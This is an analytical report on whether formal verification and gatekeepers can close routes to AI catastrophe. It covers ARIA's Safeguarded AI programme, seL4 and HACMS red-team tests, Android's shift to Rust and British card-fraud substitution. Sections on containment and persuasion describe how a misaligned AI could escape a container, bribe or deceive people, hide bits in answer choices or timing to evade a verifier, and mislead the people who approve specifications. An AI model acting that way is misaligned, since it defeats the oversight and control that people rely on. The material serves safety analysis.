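| Sabotage of power, water or transport | Partly covered | Badly configured equipment and physical attack |
| Engineered pathogens | Partly covered | Synthesizers without the check, and other ways to obtain a pathogen |
| Secret training of a dangerous AI | Partly covered | Chips and data centres outside the scheme |
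| Many smaller harms that weaken society | Partly covered | Propaganda, unemployment and distrust |
| Persuading, deceiving or bribing people | Uncovered | The whole route, except for an AI that can barely communicate |
| Gaining money and influence by lawful work | Uncovered | The whole route |
| Owners who hand over control to keep up with rivals | Uncovered | The whole route |

Proofs could address "pure cyber" attacks, which work by sending data to a system whose code then misbehaves. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals on cybersecurity from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government body that funds work on guaranteed safe AI, gives a rough estimate that these attacks account for 30–40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. The estimate excludes attacks that rely on phishing, other ways of deceiving people, or tampering with a supplier's products.

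ARIA concludes that a robust defence would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide, but its estimate appears not to allow for attackers switching methods. If pure cyber attacks cause 35% of losses and proofs stop them all, losses fall by 35% only if the attackers give up. If they turn to phishing and make half as much from it, losses fall by 17.5%. ARIA argues that defenders could concentrate their limited resources on the remaining routes, which would raise the cost of a successful attack. That is plausible for crime, but the cost of everyday crime is a poor guide to which routes lead to catastrophe.

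### The case that narrow guarantees barely matter

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which Ammann quotes at length, Andrew Dickson argues that guarantees will not cover the most serious threats. A proof applies to a simplified model, and the world may differ from it. He writes that the guarantee for the Perseverance mission to Mars covered the onboard software but not the landing, which a short circuit could still have ruined. He expects no guarantees that DNA synthesizers are safe, that drones will never hurt anyone or that chatbots will never misinform. He thinks a guarantee against loss of control over AI is even less likely, because that problem is harder.

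He also doubts that AI will help in time. AI is getting better at writing proofs, but he thinks many of the hardest problems are in modelling and specification. If engineers have to wait for a superintelligent AI to do that work, the guarantees will come too late.

Dickson's step from drones and chatbots to loss of control is weak, because a guarantee can hinder a rogue AI without predicting what it will do. If no input can make a program write outside its own memory, that holds whether the input comes from a person or a rogue AI. His point about models is much stronger when the specification concerns the physical world, as it does for the drone. Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that people can at least inspect those assumptions when they are written down in a world model.

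Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much. He points out that a model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training, are far too many to verify. Ammann and Omohundro largely agree, so they would check an AI's outputs instead. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that using a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. He would prefer people to spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

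He welcomes verified software but thinks work on the safety of general-purpose AI will still be needed, because such AI will be better than conventional software at some tasks and people will use it for them. He also thinks that keeping AI as a mere tool wouldn't last, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that queries it for the best action and carries out the answer.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates defend the plan's feasibility by pointing to closed, well-understood domains, but defend its importance by pointing to the need for guarantees on current or near-future AI. He adds that monitoring for errors would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is unfair, since the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor tests that model. But because of that dependence, some risk remains on every route the plan closes.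 His complaint about importance is more serious, because the routes that engineers can close with most confidence may not be the ones that carry most of the risk.

### Protecting the targets

Ammann answers that secured infrastructure would limit the havoc that a rogue person or a rogue AI can cause. Omohundro also wants to protect infrastructure because alignment work and safety testing may improve future models but can't change the open models that people have already downloaded and can retrain for cyberattacks. He thinks even small models running on phones may be powerful enough to do harm. If a power station's software has no exploitable flaws, it doesn't matter which model the attacker uses.

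This argument also affects where the gatekeepers should go. Criminals won't install a gatekeeper around their own AI, since that kind depends on the operator's cooperation, but one at the target, such as a check inside a DNA synthesizer, restrains everyone who uses that machine.

Protecting only some targets is still worthwhile if the attackers are people with limited means, or if the harm stays local. A country with a secure grid can keep its lights on when hackers black out its neighbour. The benefit is greater when many systems share a component. According to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, governments and companies around the world shut down websites on 22 October 2026, after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Proving that such a component has no critical flaws would protect every site that depends on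 it.

One commenter on Ammann's post argues that building a well-behaved AI achieves little if a hostile state steals a copy and uses it for its own ends. Protecting AI companies against theft is another good place to start, because attackers who can't build such a model themselves all rely on stealing one. This protection matters less as open models improve, because fewer attackers need to steal a model.

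Protecting only some targets does much less against a rogue AI that can try everything. Omohundro says that powerful AIs are likely to find and exploit every vulnerability. If he is right, every unproved system remains open to attack. His long-term goal is for all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and he thinks the risk is highest before then. His argument is a good reason to start hardening systems, but it also implies that half-finished hardening would leave most of the danger from such an AI in place.

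### Adding up narrow applications

Ammann accepts that each application would be narrow, but she expects many of them to add up to broad protection because engineers can reuse the same methods for each one. Of all her replies, this one depends most on covering nearly every route, because closing the first few barely lowers the risk when an adversary has many promising routes.

The applications would also be mostly in domains that suit the method. Suppose an adversary has seven routes to catastrophe through machinery and three through people, all independent and each with a 50% chance of success. Closing all seven machinery routes still leaves an 87.5% chance of catastrophe, and further proofs about machinery cannot lower it.

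Proofs are becoming easier to produce, which makes it more realistic to cover all the machinery. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications, in which off-the-shelf language models wrote verified programs for 82%, 44% or 27% of the tasks, depending on the programming language. However, the models were given the specifications, so these results don't address Dickson's worry about who will write them. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from ARIA, asks whether the methods are ready for an effort as large as the one to fix the millennium bug. Even if such an effort succeeded, the routes through people would remain open.

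### A limited range of AI

Ammann intends the plan for AIs within a limited range of ability. These AIs might manipulate those who talk to them, copy themselves out of a laboratory, or greatly help people to cause large-scale harm, but they could not discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. She wants to keep them in a high-security container that still lets useful answers out.

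An AI inside the container has to get past it whatever it plans to do next, so the container is a step shared by all of that AI's routes to catastrophe. But each container holds only one AI. Suppose twenty developers each run a powerful AI, and each AI independently has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 18.2%. If fifteen of the developers use perfect containers, it falls to 4.9%.

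Containing some AIs reduces the risk from misaligned AI nearly in proportion to the number contained, because a contained AI can't switch to being an uncontained one. It reduces the risk from misuse much less, because a person who wants an AI's help with an attack can go to one of the other five developers or use an open model.

The guarantees hold only up to a certain level of AI ability. An AI that could exploit unknown physics might do things that the world model doesn't allow for, so the proofs would no longer apply. If developers keep making AI more capable, the guarantees can last only until AI passes that level, and the plan gives developers time to find a method that works beyond it.

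### Guarantees that rivals can check

Ammann also argues that proofs could help rivals cooperate even if they don't trust each other. For example, a company or a state might prove that its data centre had used no more than an agreed amount of computing power to train a model. With suitable cryptography, it could do so without revealing its commercial or military secrets.

Dickson asks how an inspector could know that a machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann proposes tying the proof to the machine cryptographically, but accepts that people would also need good reason to believe that nobody had tampered with the hardware.

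This use of proofs doesn't require a separate guarantee for every route, because a limit on training would slow all the routes that need a more capable AI than anyone has built. But nearly every large data centre would have to take part, since one hidden site could defeat the agreement. The limit also wouldn't address models that are already dangerous.

### What persuasion leaves open

A system proven to require the right password will still admit an AI that has talked a clerk into revealing it. The proof remains correct because the system has behaved as its designers specified. An AI also does not need a software flaw to persuade a minister, hire a crowd or win over the engineer who can switch off the gatekeeper.

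One strict defence in Ammann's post is to limit how much an AI can communicate. The verifier would accept an answer only with proof that it is correct and that no other answer is. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, so it would control at most one bit of information and couldn't hide a message in its choice between several correct answers.

Over 1,000 uses, however, an AI could send 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, which is enough for a short bribe or threat. Another commenter notes that it might also send signals through the time it takes to answer. Operators would therefore have to limit how often they used the AI and hide signals like this from anyone who might act on them.

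Few useful tasks, including drafting a contract or advising a patient, have a provably unique answer. Restricting AI to tasks that do would probably allow only a small fraction of economically valuable work. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to relax the restriction, and people who run open models would never adopt it.

Persuasion could also reopen closed routes. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann notes that as machines produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which people have to understand and check. An AI that helps to draft specifications might mislead the people who approve them, and if many projects reuse the same specification, one deception could reopen several routes at once. Partly for this reason, Ammann wants human experts to write the world models with help from narrow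 AI systems, rather than have the work completely automated.

### How ARIA changed its plans

ARIA has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple launched and Ammann now directs. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a gatekeeper. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

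In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on safety guarantees for practical uses. A team working on drug supply chains has since interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the industry's processes, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA has also funded 22 projects on the underlying mathematics. This work is useful preparation, but none of it closes a route to catastrophe yet.

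In November 2025, ARIA abandoned an £18 million award for developing specialised AI to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA put the money into the tools instead. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

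ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It had started from the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which it now considered false. Omohundro had warned about this situation, in which gatekeepers around some AIs do nothing to restrain the others.

Ammann wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. If every powerful AI had to act through a gatekeeper, all their routes to catastrophe would pass through it. Verified software closes only some of those routes, so the programme's value now depends on whether partial coverage is worth the cost.

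ARIA planned to spend £20 million on three to six teams of builders and one team of attackers for the new cybersecurity work. The builders spend six weeks verifying a piece of software, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and the builders then take a week to learn from the result and choose their next target. Hatfield-Dodds had called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration, which this would provide. But even if the attackers find no flaw in a week, a more capable AI might. HACMS, an American military project, had already shown that verified software can withstand expert attackers, so ARIA mainly has to establish whether AI can make such software cheap enough to use widely.

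By late 2026, ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets ranged from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. ARIA had opened another funding call in September, from which it expected to fund a small number of projects. It had described the eight projects' aims but had not yet reported results. The whole programme is due to end in 2027.

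## Verified software and what attackers turn to instead

Engineers have used verified software in drones, cars and military systems long enough to judge how well it works. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional fault in its verified code since the team completed the main proof in 2009. Attackers facing such software have to target unverified code, the hardware or the people who log in instead.

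### What the proof covers

Every program on a computer depends on the operating system, so an attacker who takes it over controls everything else. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, notes that mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. At the usual rate of one to three faults per thousand lines, each must contain thousands of faults.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it contains only the part of an operating system that needs full control of the machine. It has about 10,000 lines of code. File storage, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs, and seL4 keeps them apart. Each program can reach only the memory and communication channels that the system's designers have granted it. Small size alone doesn't make a kernel safe, and Heiser points to critical flaws in three commercial systems built on microkernels.

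The main proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that the kernel's code can do only what its specification allows. The team first wrote an abstract specification of what each operation does and a more detailed one of how the kernel does it, and proved that the detailed version never departs from the abstract one. They then proved that the code, written in C, never departs from the detailed version. Both steps relied on invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every operation. Together, some of these invariants guarantee that the kernel never reuses a piece of memory while something else still refers to it.

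Further proofs build on this one. For some processors, the team has proved that the compiler, the tool that turns C into machine instructions, translated the kernel correctly. Other proofs show that seL4 can stop one program from reading or changing another's data or using up its resources without permission. Several common kinds of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, cannot occur in the verified code.

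No proof can show that a specification matches what people want, because their wishes are informal. The security proofs help by showing that the specification has some of the properties users care about. The specification is also about a third as long as the C code, so it is easier to check.

### What the proof cost

Proving the functional correctness of about 8,500 lines of C took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. The team spent another nine person-years on reusable tools and methods. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) estimates the cost at $350 per line. At that price, ten million lines would cost $3.5 billion.

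A large system would probably cost even more per line, because verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. Heiser explains that splitting a system into ten independent modules could in theory cut the work to a tenth, but the parts of a microkernel depend on each other too closely for that.

Changing verified software also takes a lot of work. The team once changed how programs reply to messages, which affected less than 5% of the code, but repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort. A company that updates its product every week could hardly work this way unless most updates didn't touch the verified part.

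Before the team began to verify the C code, people using and adapting the kernel had found 16 defects in it. The team found another 144 while verifying it. Most were simple slips such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The price of verification looks better when compared with conventional certification, which by an industry rule of thumb would have cost about $87 million for a kernel of this size without proving that the code was correct.

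Some software takes much less work to verify. *The HACMS program*, an account of a military research project, reports that CompCert, a verified C compiler, took three person-years. It is easy to state what makes a compiler correct: the translated program must behave like the original. Nobody has found a comparably short description of a correct microkernel. This matters for verified hardening because the correct behaviour of the systems most worth protecting is not always easy to describe.

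Skilled people are also scarce. *The HACMS program* cites a 2006 study that found fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods worldwide. Heiser adds that most successful seL4 products came from teams that worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of their university.

### What the proof takes for granted

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proof of the seL4 kernel holds. On Arm processors, the kernel includes about 340 lines of low-level code that people have reviewed but not verified. The proof starts only after the kernel has loaded, which leaves out about 1,200 lines of start-up code. The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described and that no attached device overwrites the kernel's memory.

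System designers also have to set up the permissions correctly. If they let two components write to each other's memory, seL4 will allow it, and the components will no longer be isolated. The project has a tool that sets up a system from a written description, with a proof that the result matches the description, but only for some versions of the kernel.

Heiser notes that the proofs apply only when seL4 runs on a single processor core, although work on several cores is in progress. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* adds that no verified version accounts for the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. The proof of the C code for the version with stronger real-time features is due in late 2027, according to the Foundation's *Development Roadmap*. A buyer who hears that a product runs seL4 should ask which version it runs.

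According to the seL4 Foundation, the verification company Proofcraft has now extended the proof of confidentiality to 64-bit Arm processors. One of the proof's assumptions, that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak, is known to be false, because real processors also leak information through timing. Programs share a cache, a small and fast store of recently used data, and what one program does there can affect how fast another runs. A spying program may be able to infer a secret from these delays. The proof doesn't rule out this kind of attack, called a side-channel attack, because the model doesn't include time.

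*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, June 2026) describes work towards proofs that would cover this kind of leak. Until those proofs are complete, anyone who needs to keep secrets from a program on the same machine has to rely on other protection.

A timing attack can only read data, and the proof that programs can't alter each other's data doesn't depend on the false assumption. But if the attacker reads a key that authorises commands, they may be able to send commands that the system accepts as genuine, while every part of the system behaves exactly as specified. Faulty or physically disturbed hardware is worse, because it can invalidate all the proofs at once.

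### The HACMS tests

The strongest evidence that verified software resists attack comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers and first gave them six weeks with several unmodified vehicles, along with their documentation and source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over a small quadcopter in flight, and they could have crashed Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter, or sent it wherever they liked.

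According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the researchers started with the quadcopter and rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code using formal methods. They proved that the new software was free of memory errors and ignored any message that didn't come from an authorised sender. This guarantee is weaker than seL4's, since a program with no memory errors can still do the wrong thing. The red team again had six weeks and all the source code, but this time it could not break in.

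For the next round, the researchers put seL4 on the computer that handles communication and navigation, in both the quadcopter and the helicopter, and ran ordinary, unverified Linux software for the camera in a separate compartment. The red team failed to break in from outside. The researchers then gave it full administrator access to the Linux compartment. After six weeks, it still couldn't get out of the compartment or disrupt the vehicle. During one quadcopter flight, the red team wrecked the camera software, and the aircraft kept flying normally.

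*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a February 2017 test flight in which the helicopter was attacked by hostile camera software and by a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. The attacks damaged some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight. DARPA says the two test pilots on board noticed no difference in how the aircraft handled.

Most of the software on these vehicles had no full proof of correctness. Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in verification, first ran the existing software on top of seL4, then split it into compartments and rewrote the most critical ones. This worked because an attack that starts in the camera software has to pass through seL4's barriers to reach the flight controls. All such attacks face the same barriers, so about 10,000 lines of verified code could protect a much larger system.

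Later in the programme, the researchers added verified software that keeps the helicopter inside a set area. In demonstrations, the aircraft stayed inside that area even when a disloyal mechanic loaded malicious software or a camera came with it already installed. The design therefore also limits what an attacker can do through an insider or a supplier.

The first round of tests excluded attacks on the hardware and any that needed physical access to the quadcopter. The security analysis also left out radio jamming, and an enemy could still shoot the aircraft down. The developers acknowledge that the argument linking the separate proofs to the safety of the whole vehicle remained partly informal.

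A few failed attacks are also weak evidence of security by themselves. If a red team had a one-in-five chance of succeeding in each of five independent exercises, it would fail all five about a third of the time. At the 2021 DEF CON conference, DARPA invited hackers to take over a drone protected by seL4, and they also failed. These results are persuasive mainly because the proofs predicted them and explain why the attacks failed.

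### Where verified systems failed

Researchers have also looked for faults in verified software. One team built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, and used it to test 11 compilers. They ran each program through several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. They reported 325 faults, including some in every compiler.

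CompCert was one of the 11 compilers tested. The researchers found six faults that made it produce wrong programs, all in the front end, which reads the C code and which the proof didn't yet cover. Two more arose because its description of the processor did not limit the size of a certain number, but another tool caught these before they could do harm. The researchers found no faults in the middle of the compiler, where the proof applied, after six years of processor time. Every other compiler had faults there. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end.

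Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which store copies of data on several computers and must keep them consistent even when machines or connections fail. They found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

Eleven of the 16 faults were in the thin layer of code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Chapar, for example, assumed that the network delivers each message exactly once, but real networks sometimes lose or repeat them. Three faults were in the verification tools, and two of these could have led the tools to accept an incorrect program. The remaining two were in specifications. In more than eight months, the team found no faults in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers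 agree on the data. Unverified systems of the same type have many faults in their protocols.

| System | Faults in the verified core | Faults elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | None since 2009 | Small defects in every class of unverified code |
| CompCert | None in the middle of the compiler | Six in the front end, two from the processor description |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | None in the protocols | 11 in connecting code, three in tools, two in specifications |

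Each of the three distributed systems had at least one fault that affected its results or its guarantees, though all three were research prototypes and a commercial product might do better. A route counted as closed because its software has a proof therefore still carries some risk of such faults, and that risk will be higher where the verified part has many connections to other code.

The pattern also makes the remaining work easier, because defenders can concentrate their testing on a small area. The connecting code in these systems was only a few hundred lines, and Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool that automatically detects 13 of the 16 faults. Attackers can also focus on this code, so defenders need to test it before release.

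Larger systems have more such connections. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". Each component may behave as proved while the combined system does something nobody intended.

### Android's change of language

Full verification is too expensive for most software, but some programming languages prevent one large class of flaw at much lower cost. In C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Memory-safe languages such as Rust use automatic checks to rule out most of these mistakes. *The HACMS program* describes this kind of check as the easiest formal method to apply on a large scale and the one with the weakest guarantee.

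Since 2019, Google has written a growing share of new Android code in memory-safe languages. It left most of the old code in place, and flaws in that code become rarer as people find and fix them. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the yearly number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Google says that its Rust code has about a thousandth as many of these flaws per line as its C and C++ code.

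Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's flaws at the start of this period to 24% at the end, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. If these shares refer to the same flaws as the counts, the two together give a rough estimate of how the number of other flaws changed.

| Android flaws | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety flaws | 223 | Fewer than 50 |
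| Share of all flaws | 76% | 24% |
| All flaws (calculated) | About 293 | At most 208 |
| Other flaws (calculated) | About 70 | At most 158 |

The number of other flaws probably rose, and may have roughly doubled. It would have stayed at 70 only if there were just 22 memory-safety flaws in 2024, and Google is unlikely to have described 22 as "fewer than 50". The total still fell by at least 29%, but memory-safety flaws fell by at least 78%, so counting only the flaws that Google targeted would exaggerate the overall improvement.

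Attackers did not necessarily cause the increase. The figures are for reported flaws, so they may have risen because Android grew, or because researchers spent more time on other kinds of flaw once memory errors became scarce. The second explanation would be a mild form of substitution, because attackers have the same reason to change what they look for.

*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20% of Android's total for the first time in 2025. That share could have fallen because memory-safety flaws became rarer or because other flaws became more common, so it alone doesn't show whether Android had fewer flaws than the year before.

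### The most that perfect code could remove

On ARIA's rough estimate, losses from cyberattacks would fall by 30–40% if all software did exactly what its designers intended and the attackers who had relied on software flaws gave up. If those attackers all switched to other methods and did just as much damage, losses would not fall at all.

Android's figures allow a rough estimate of what a cheaper programme might achieve, assuming that software flaws account for 35% of losses, that other software resembles Android, and that every flaw does equal harm. Removing all memory-safety flaws would then cut total losses by about 27%, if nothing replaced them. If the total number of flaws fell by only 29%, as it may have done in Android, losses would fall by about 10%. Neither figure accounts for attackers moving to phishing or stolen passwords.

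For ordinary crime, the true reduction is probably nearer the bottom of the range. Most losses already come from methods that don't need a software flaw, so criminals who lose one method can find tools, partners and experience for the others. As in the earlier budget example, closing the cheapest route achieves little when the next one costs only slightly more. Someone who wants to crash a particular helicopter would find it harder to switch methods, because there are far fewer people to deceive and passwords to steal.

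However, these calculations cover only how an attack begins. An intruder who gets in with a stolen password may still need software flaws to move from one machine to the next, and HACMS showed that verified barriers can prevent this movement. If half of the losses from the other methods depended on it, perfect barriers would remove another 32.5% of the total, bringing the combined reduction to 67.5%. The barriers would not stop an intruder who stole the password of an administrator with access to everything.

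A defender with a limited budget may do better to verify the barriers inside a system than the software at its edge. Flawless software at the edge stops only attackers who would have exploited a flaw there, while internal barriers also limit those who get in by deceiving someone. Finding another way into a system is usually easier than finding another way past a barrier that surrounds the target.

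### Cheaper proofs and cheaper attacks

Proofs were already taking less work before AI could help much. The seL4 team wrote most of its proof by hand, but *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* notes that newer projects increasingly use tools that find proofs automatically. Heiser describes LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4 in which most components have fewer than 500 lines of code. Early trials suggest that automatic tools can verify components this small one at a time, because seL4 keeps them separate.

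Simpler designs help as well. A second-year student wrote a LionsOS driver for a network device in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. Rewriting old software in this style has always taken a lot of skilled labour, but AI that writes code well could make it affordable. In the 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, language models could already produce verified programs for many small tasks when given the specification.

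Effort grows with the square of the specification's length, though, so if proofs cost a hundredth as much, the same budget would cover a specification only ten times as long, unless engineers could divide the system into independent parts. Cheaper proofs would also leave people with more specifications and connections to check, and much of the remaining risk lies in these.

AI also makes attacks less work. In the models by Murray and colleagues, the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of nine scenarios. The red team in the HACMS tests had six weeks, while an attacker with enough computing power could run many copies of an AI for months. The copies still couldn't exploit a memory error that a proof has ruled out, but they could search the surrounding unverified code far more thoroughly than a human team.

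Defenders have a reason to act early, because if AI can find most of the flaws in a piece of software, developers can use it to find and fix them before release. Old devices that nobody updates don't benefit, and their flaws become easier to exploit every year. Verification is most valuable for software that will be used for a long time, because a sound proof doesn't weaken as attackers improve, as long as its assumptions still hold.

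AI may also lower the cost of the routes that remain open. In tests during 2026, AI agents tried to influence people. In the budget example, the cheapest route cost 10 units and the next 12. If AI halved the cost of the second route to 6 units, 94% of attackers could afford it, up from the 90% who could afford at least one route before. Closing the first route would then make no difference, because the second would already be cheaper.

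## Chip cards and the move of fraud to other channels

British card fraud is a good test of what attackers do after defenders close a route, because the industry has published its losses by type for more than twenty years. In the mid-2000s, British banks introduced chip and PIN, which had customers put a chip card into a terminal and type a secret number instead of signing. This largely closed one route, the use of counterfeit cards at British shop tills. Total losses fell for two years, then rose above their old level as criminals used copied cards abroad and stolen card details online.

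### What the chip and the PIN protect

Older cards held the account details on a magnetic stripe. A criminal could copy the stripe with a hidden reader, write the data onto a blank card and sign for goods in a shop. A chip is much harder to copy. The PIN protects against the use of genuine cards stolen from their owners or from the post. Chip and PIN became mandatory in 2005 and cost £1–2 billion, according to *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

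Two other routes stayed open. Cards kept their magnetic stripes so that they would work in countries without chip terminals, so a criminal could copy a stripe in Britain, film the owner typing the PIN, and withdraw cash from a machine abroad. Criminals could also buy things by phone, post or internet using only the details on the card, which the industry calls remote purchase, or card-not-present, fraud.

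Both counterfeiting and remote purchase fraud were growing long before the change. Levi and Handley (2002) found that by 2000, counterfeit losses had risen to more than 22 times their 1991 level and remote purchase losses to 142 times, though from a very low base.

### Twenty-two years of losses

The table gives losses on British-issued cards in millions of pounds, not adjusted for inflation. The figures up to 2008 come from APACS, then the payments industry's trade body, as published by Electronic Payments International. Those for 2009 to 2015 come from *Fraud the Facts 2019* (2019) and the rest from *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), both by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks.

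| Year | Counterfeit cards | Lost, stolen or intercepted cards | Remote purchases | Identity theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 130 | 187 | 151 | 37 | 505 |
| 2005 | 97 | 129 | 183 | 31 | 439 |
| 2006 | 99 | 84 | 213 | 32 | 427 |
| 2007 | 144 | 66 | 291 | 34 | 535 |
| 2008 | 170 | 64 | 328 | 47 | 610 |
| 2009 | 81 | 54 | 266 | 38 | 440 |
| 2010 | 48 | 53 | 227 | 38 | 365 |
| 2011 | 36 | 61 | 221 | 23 | 341 |
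| 2012 | 42 | 68 | 247 | 33 | 390 |
| 2013 | 43 | 69 | 301 | 37 | 450 |
| 2014 | 48 | 70 | 332 | 30 | 479 |
| 2015 | 46 | 86 | 398 | 38 | 568 |
| 2016 | 37 | 109 | 432 | 40 | 618 |
| 2017 | 24 | 103 | 408 | 30 | 565 |
| 2018 | 16 | 101 | 506 | 47 | 671 |
| 2019 | 13 | 100 | 470 | 38 | 621 |
| 2020 | 9 | 83 | 453 | 30 | 574 |
| 2021 | 5 | 81 | 413 | 26 | 525 |
| 2022 | 5 | 104 | 396 | 52 | 556 |
| 2023 | 5 | 107 | 361 | 79 | 551 |
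| 2024 | 4 | 115 | 413 | 62 | 593 |
| 2025 | 5 | 113 | 424 | 54 | 595 |

In 2005, counterfeit losses fell by £32.9 million and remote purchase losses rose by £32.4 million, offsetting 98% of the fall. From 2004 to 2006, remote purchase losses rose by twice as much as counterfeit losses fell.

However, chip and PIN also protected lost, stolen and intercepted cards, and losses on these fell by more than half between 2004 and 2006. Including them, the losses that chip and PIN was meant to prevent fell by £135 million. Remote purchase fraud and identity theft together rose by £57 million, which offset 42% of the fall, so total losses fell by 15%.

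Total losses passed their 2004 level in 2007 and were 21% above it in 2008. Counterfeit losses were also higher than before the change, because criminals were now using the copied cards in other countries. Fashion Capital's *Fraud the Facts 2008* (2008) reports that losses abroad rose by 77% in 2007, to £207.6 million, with the United States the leading location. They reached about £230 million in 2008, nearly double the 2006 figure, judging by the fall that Finextra's *UK card fraud plummets* (2010) reports for 2009. The increase in losses abroad accounts for about £114 million of the £183 million rise in total losses from 2006 to 2008.

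### Closing the route abroad

Counterfeit losses began to fall steadily only in 2009, a decline the industry attributes to the spread of chip terminals outside Britain. They fell by £134 million in three years, compared with £31 million in the two years after Britain's own switch to chip cards. Criminals had little reason to copy magnetic stripes once the copies no longer worked in most places. Britain's switch alone had reduced losses less because criminals could use copied cards at cash machines abroad with only a little more effort.

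Remote purchase losses also fell, by a third between 2008 and 2011, so at first nothing offset the second fall in counterfeiting. PYMNTS reports that total losses in 2010 were already the lowest since 2000. Online shops had begun using 3-D Secure, which asks customers for a password that the bank checks.

Part of this improvement may not be real. Light Blue Touchpaper points out that the official figures at the time counted the losses of banks and merchants but not those of customers whose bank refused a refund. The new passwords came with terms that made customers liable for purchases approved with them, so some of the losses may have shifted to customers. UK Finance later reported that banks and card companies refund customers in more than 98% of cases.

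By 2018, remote purchase losses had more than doubled from their 2011 level and total losses had reached a record £671 million.

### Allowing for more spending

People also spend far more on their cards than they did in 2004. Card fraud cost about 14p for every £100 spent in 2004 and 12.4p in 2008, so the rate fell while the total rose to its first peak. The rate was 5.9p in 2011, 8.4p in 2018 and 5.7p in 2025. It has fallen by about 60% since 2004, though some of that fall is due to better fraud detection. In 2025, the industry stopped 69% of attempted card fraud by value.

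The growth of online shopping explains much of the rise in remote purchase fraud. Online spending rose by 524%, from £6.6 billion in 2001 to £41.2 billion in 2008, while remote purchase losses rose by 243%. Losses per pound of online spending therefore fell by roughly 45%, but this figure is imprecise because the losses include phone and mail orders.

Comparing growth before and after chip and PIN gives a rough estimate of how much fraud moved to remote purchases. Remote purchase losses grew by about 16% a year from 2001 to 2004 and 21% a year from 2004 to 2008. At the earlier rate, they would have reached £277 million in 2008 instead of £328 million. On this estimate, less than a third of the £178 million rise since 2004 was due to fraud moving from other channels or to other new causes, and the rest would have happened anyway. Counterfeit fraud might also have kept growing without chips,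 in which case the fall in the table understates how much fraud they prevented.

Substitution also made criminals work harder. According to UK Finance, the average loss per case of remote purchase fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, partly because banks now ask customers for one-time passcodes. Criminals talk people into revealing these codes, but have to deceive many more people to steal the same amount. Cases more than doubled over the period, while total losses fell by 2%.

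The card figures leave out scams in which victims transfer the money themselves. These cost £354 million in 2018 and £576 million in 2025, nearly as much as all card fraud. Banks can now warn customers when the name on an account doesn't match the intended payee. This helps when a criminal diverts a genuine payment, but not when the victim means to pay the criminal, for example for a fake investment. Diverted payments have fallen from more than half of scam losses in 2020 to under a quarter, while losses from payments victims meant to make to the criminal rose by 35% in 2025.

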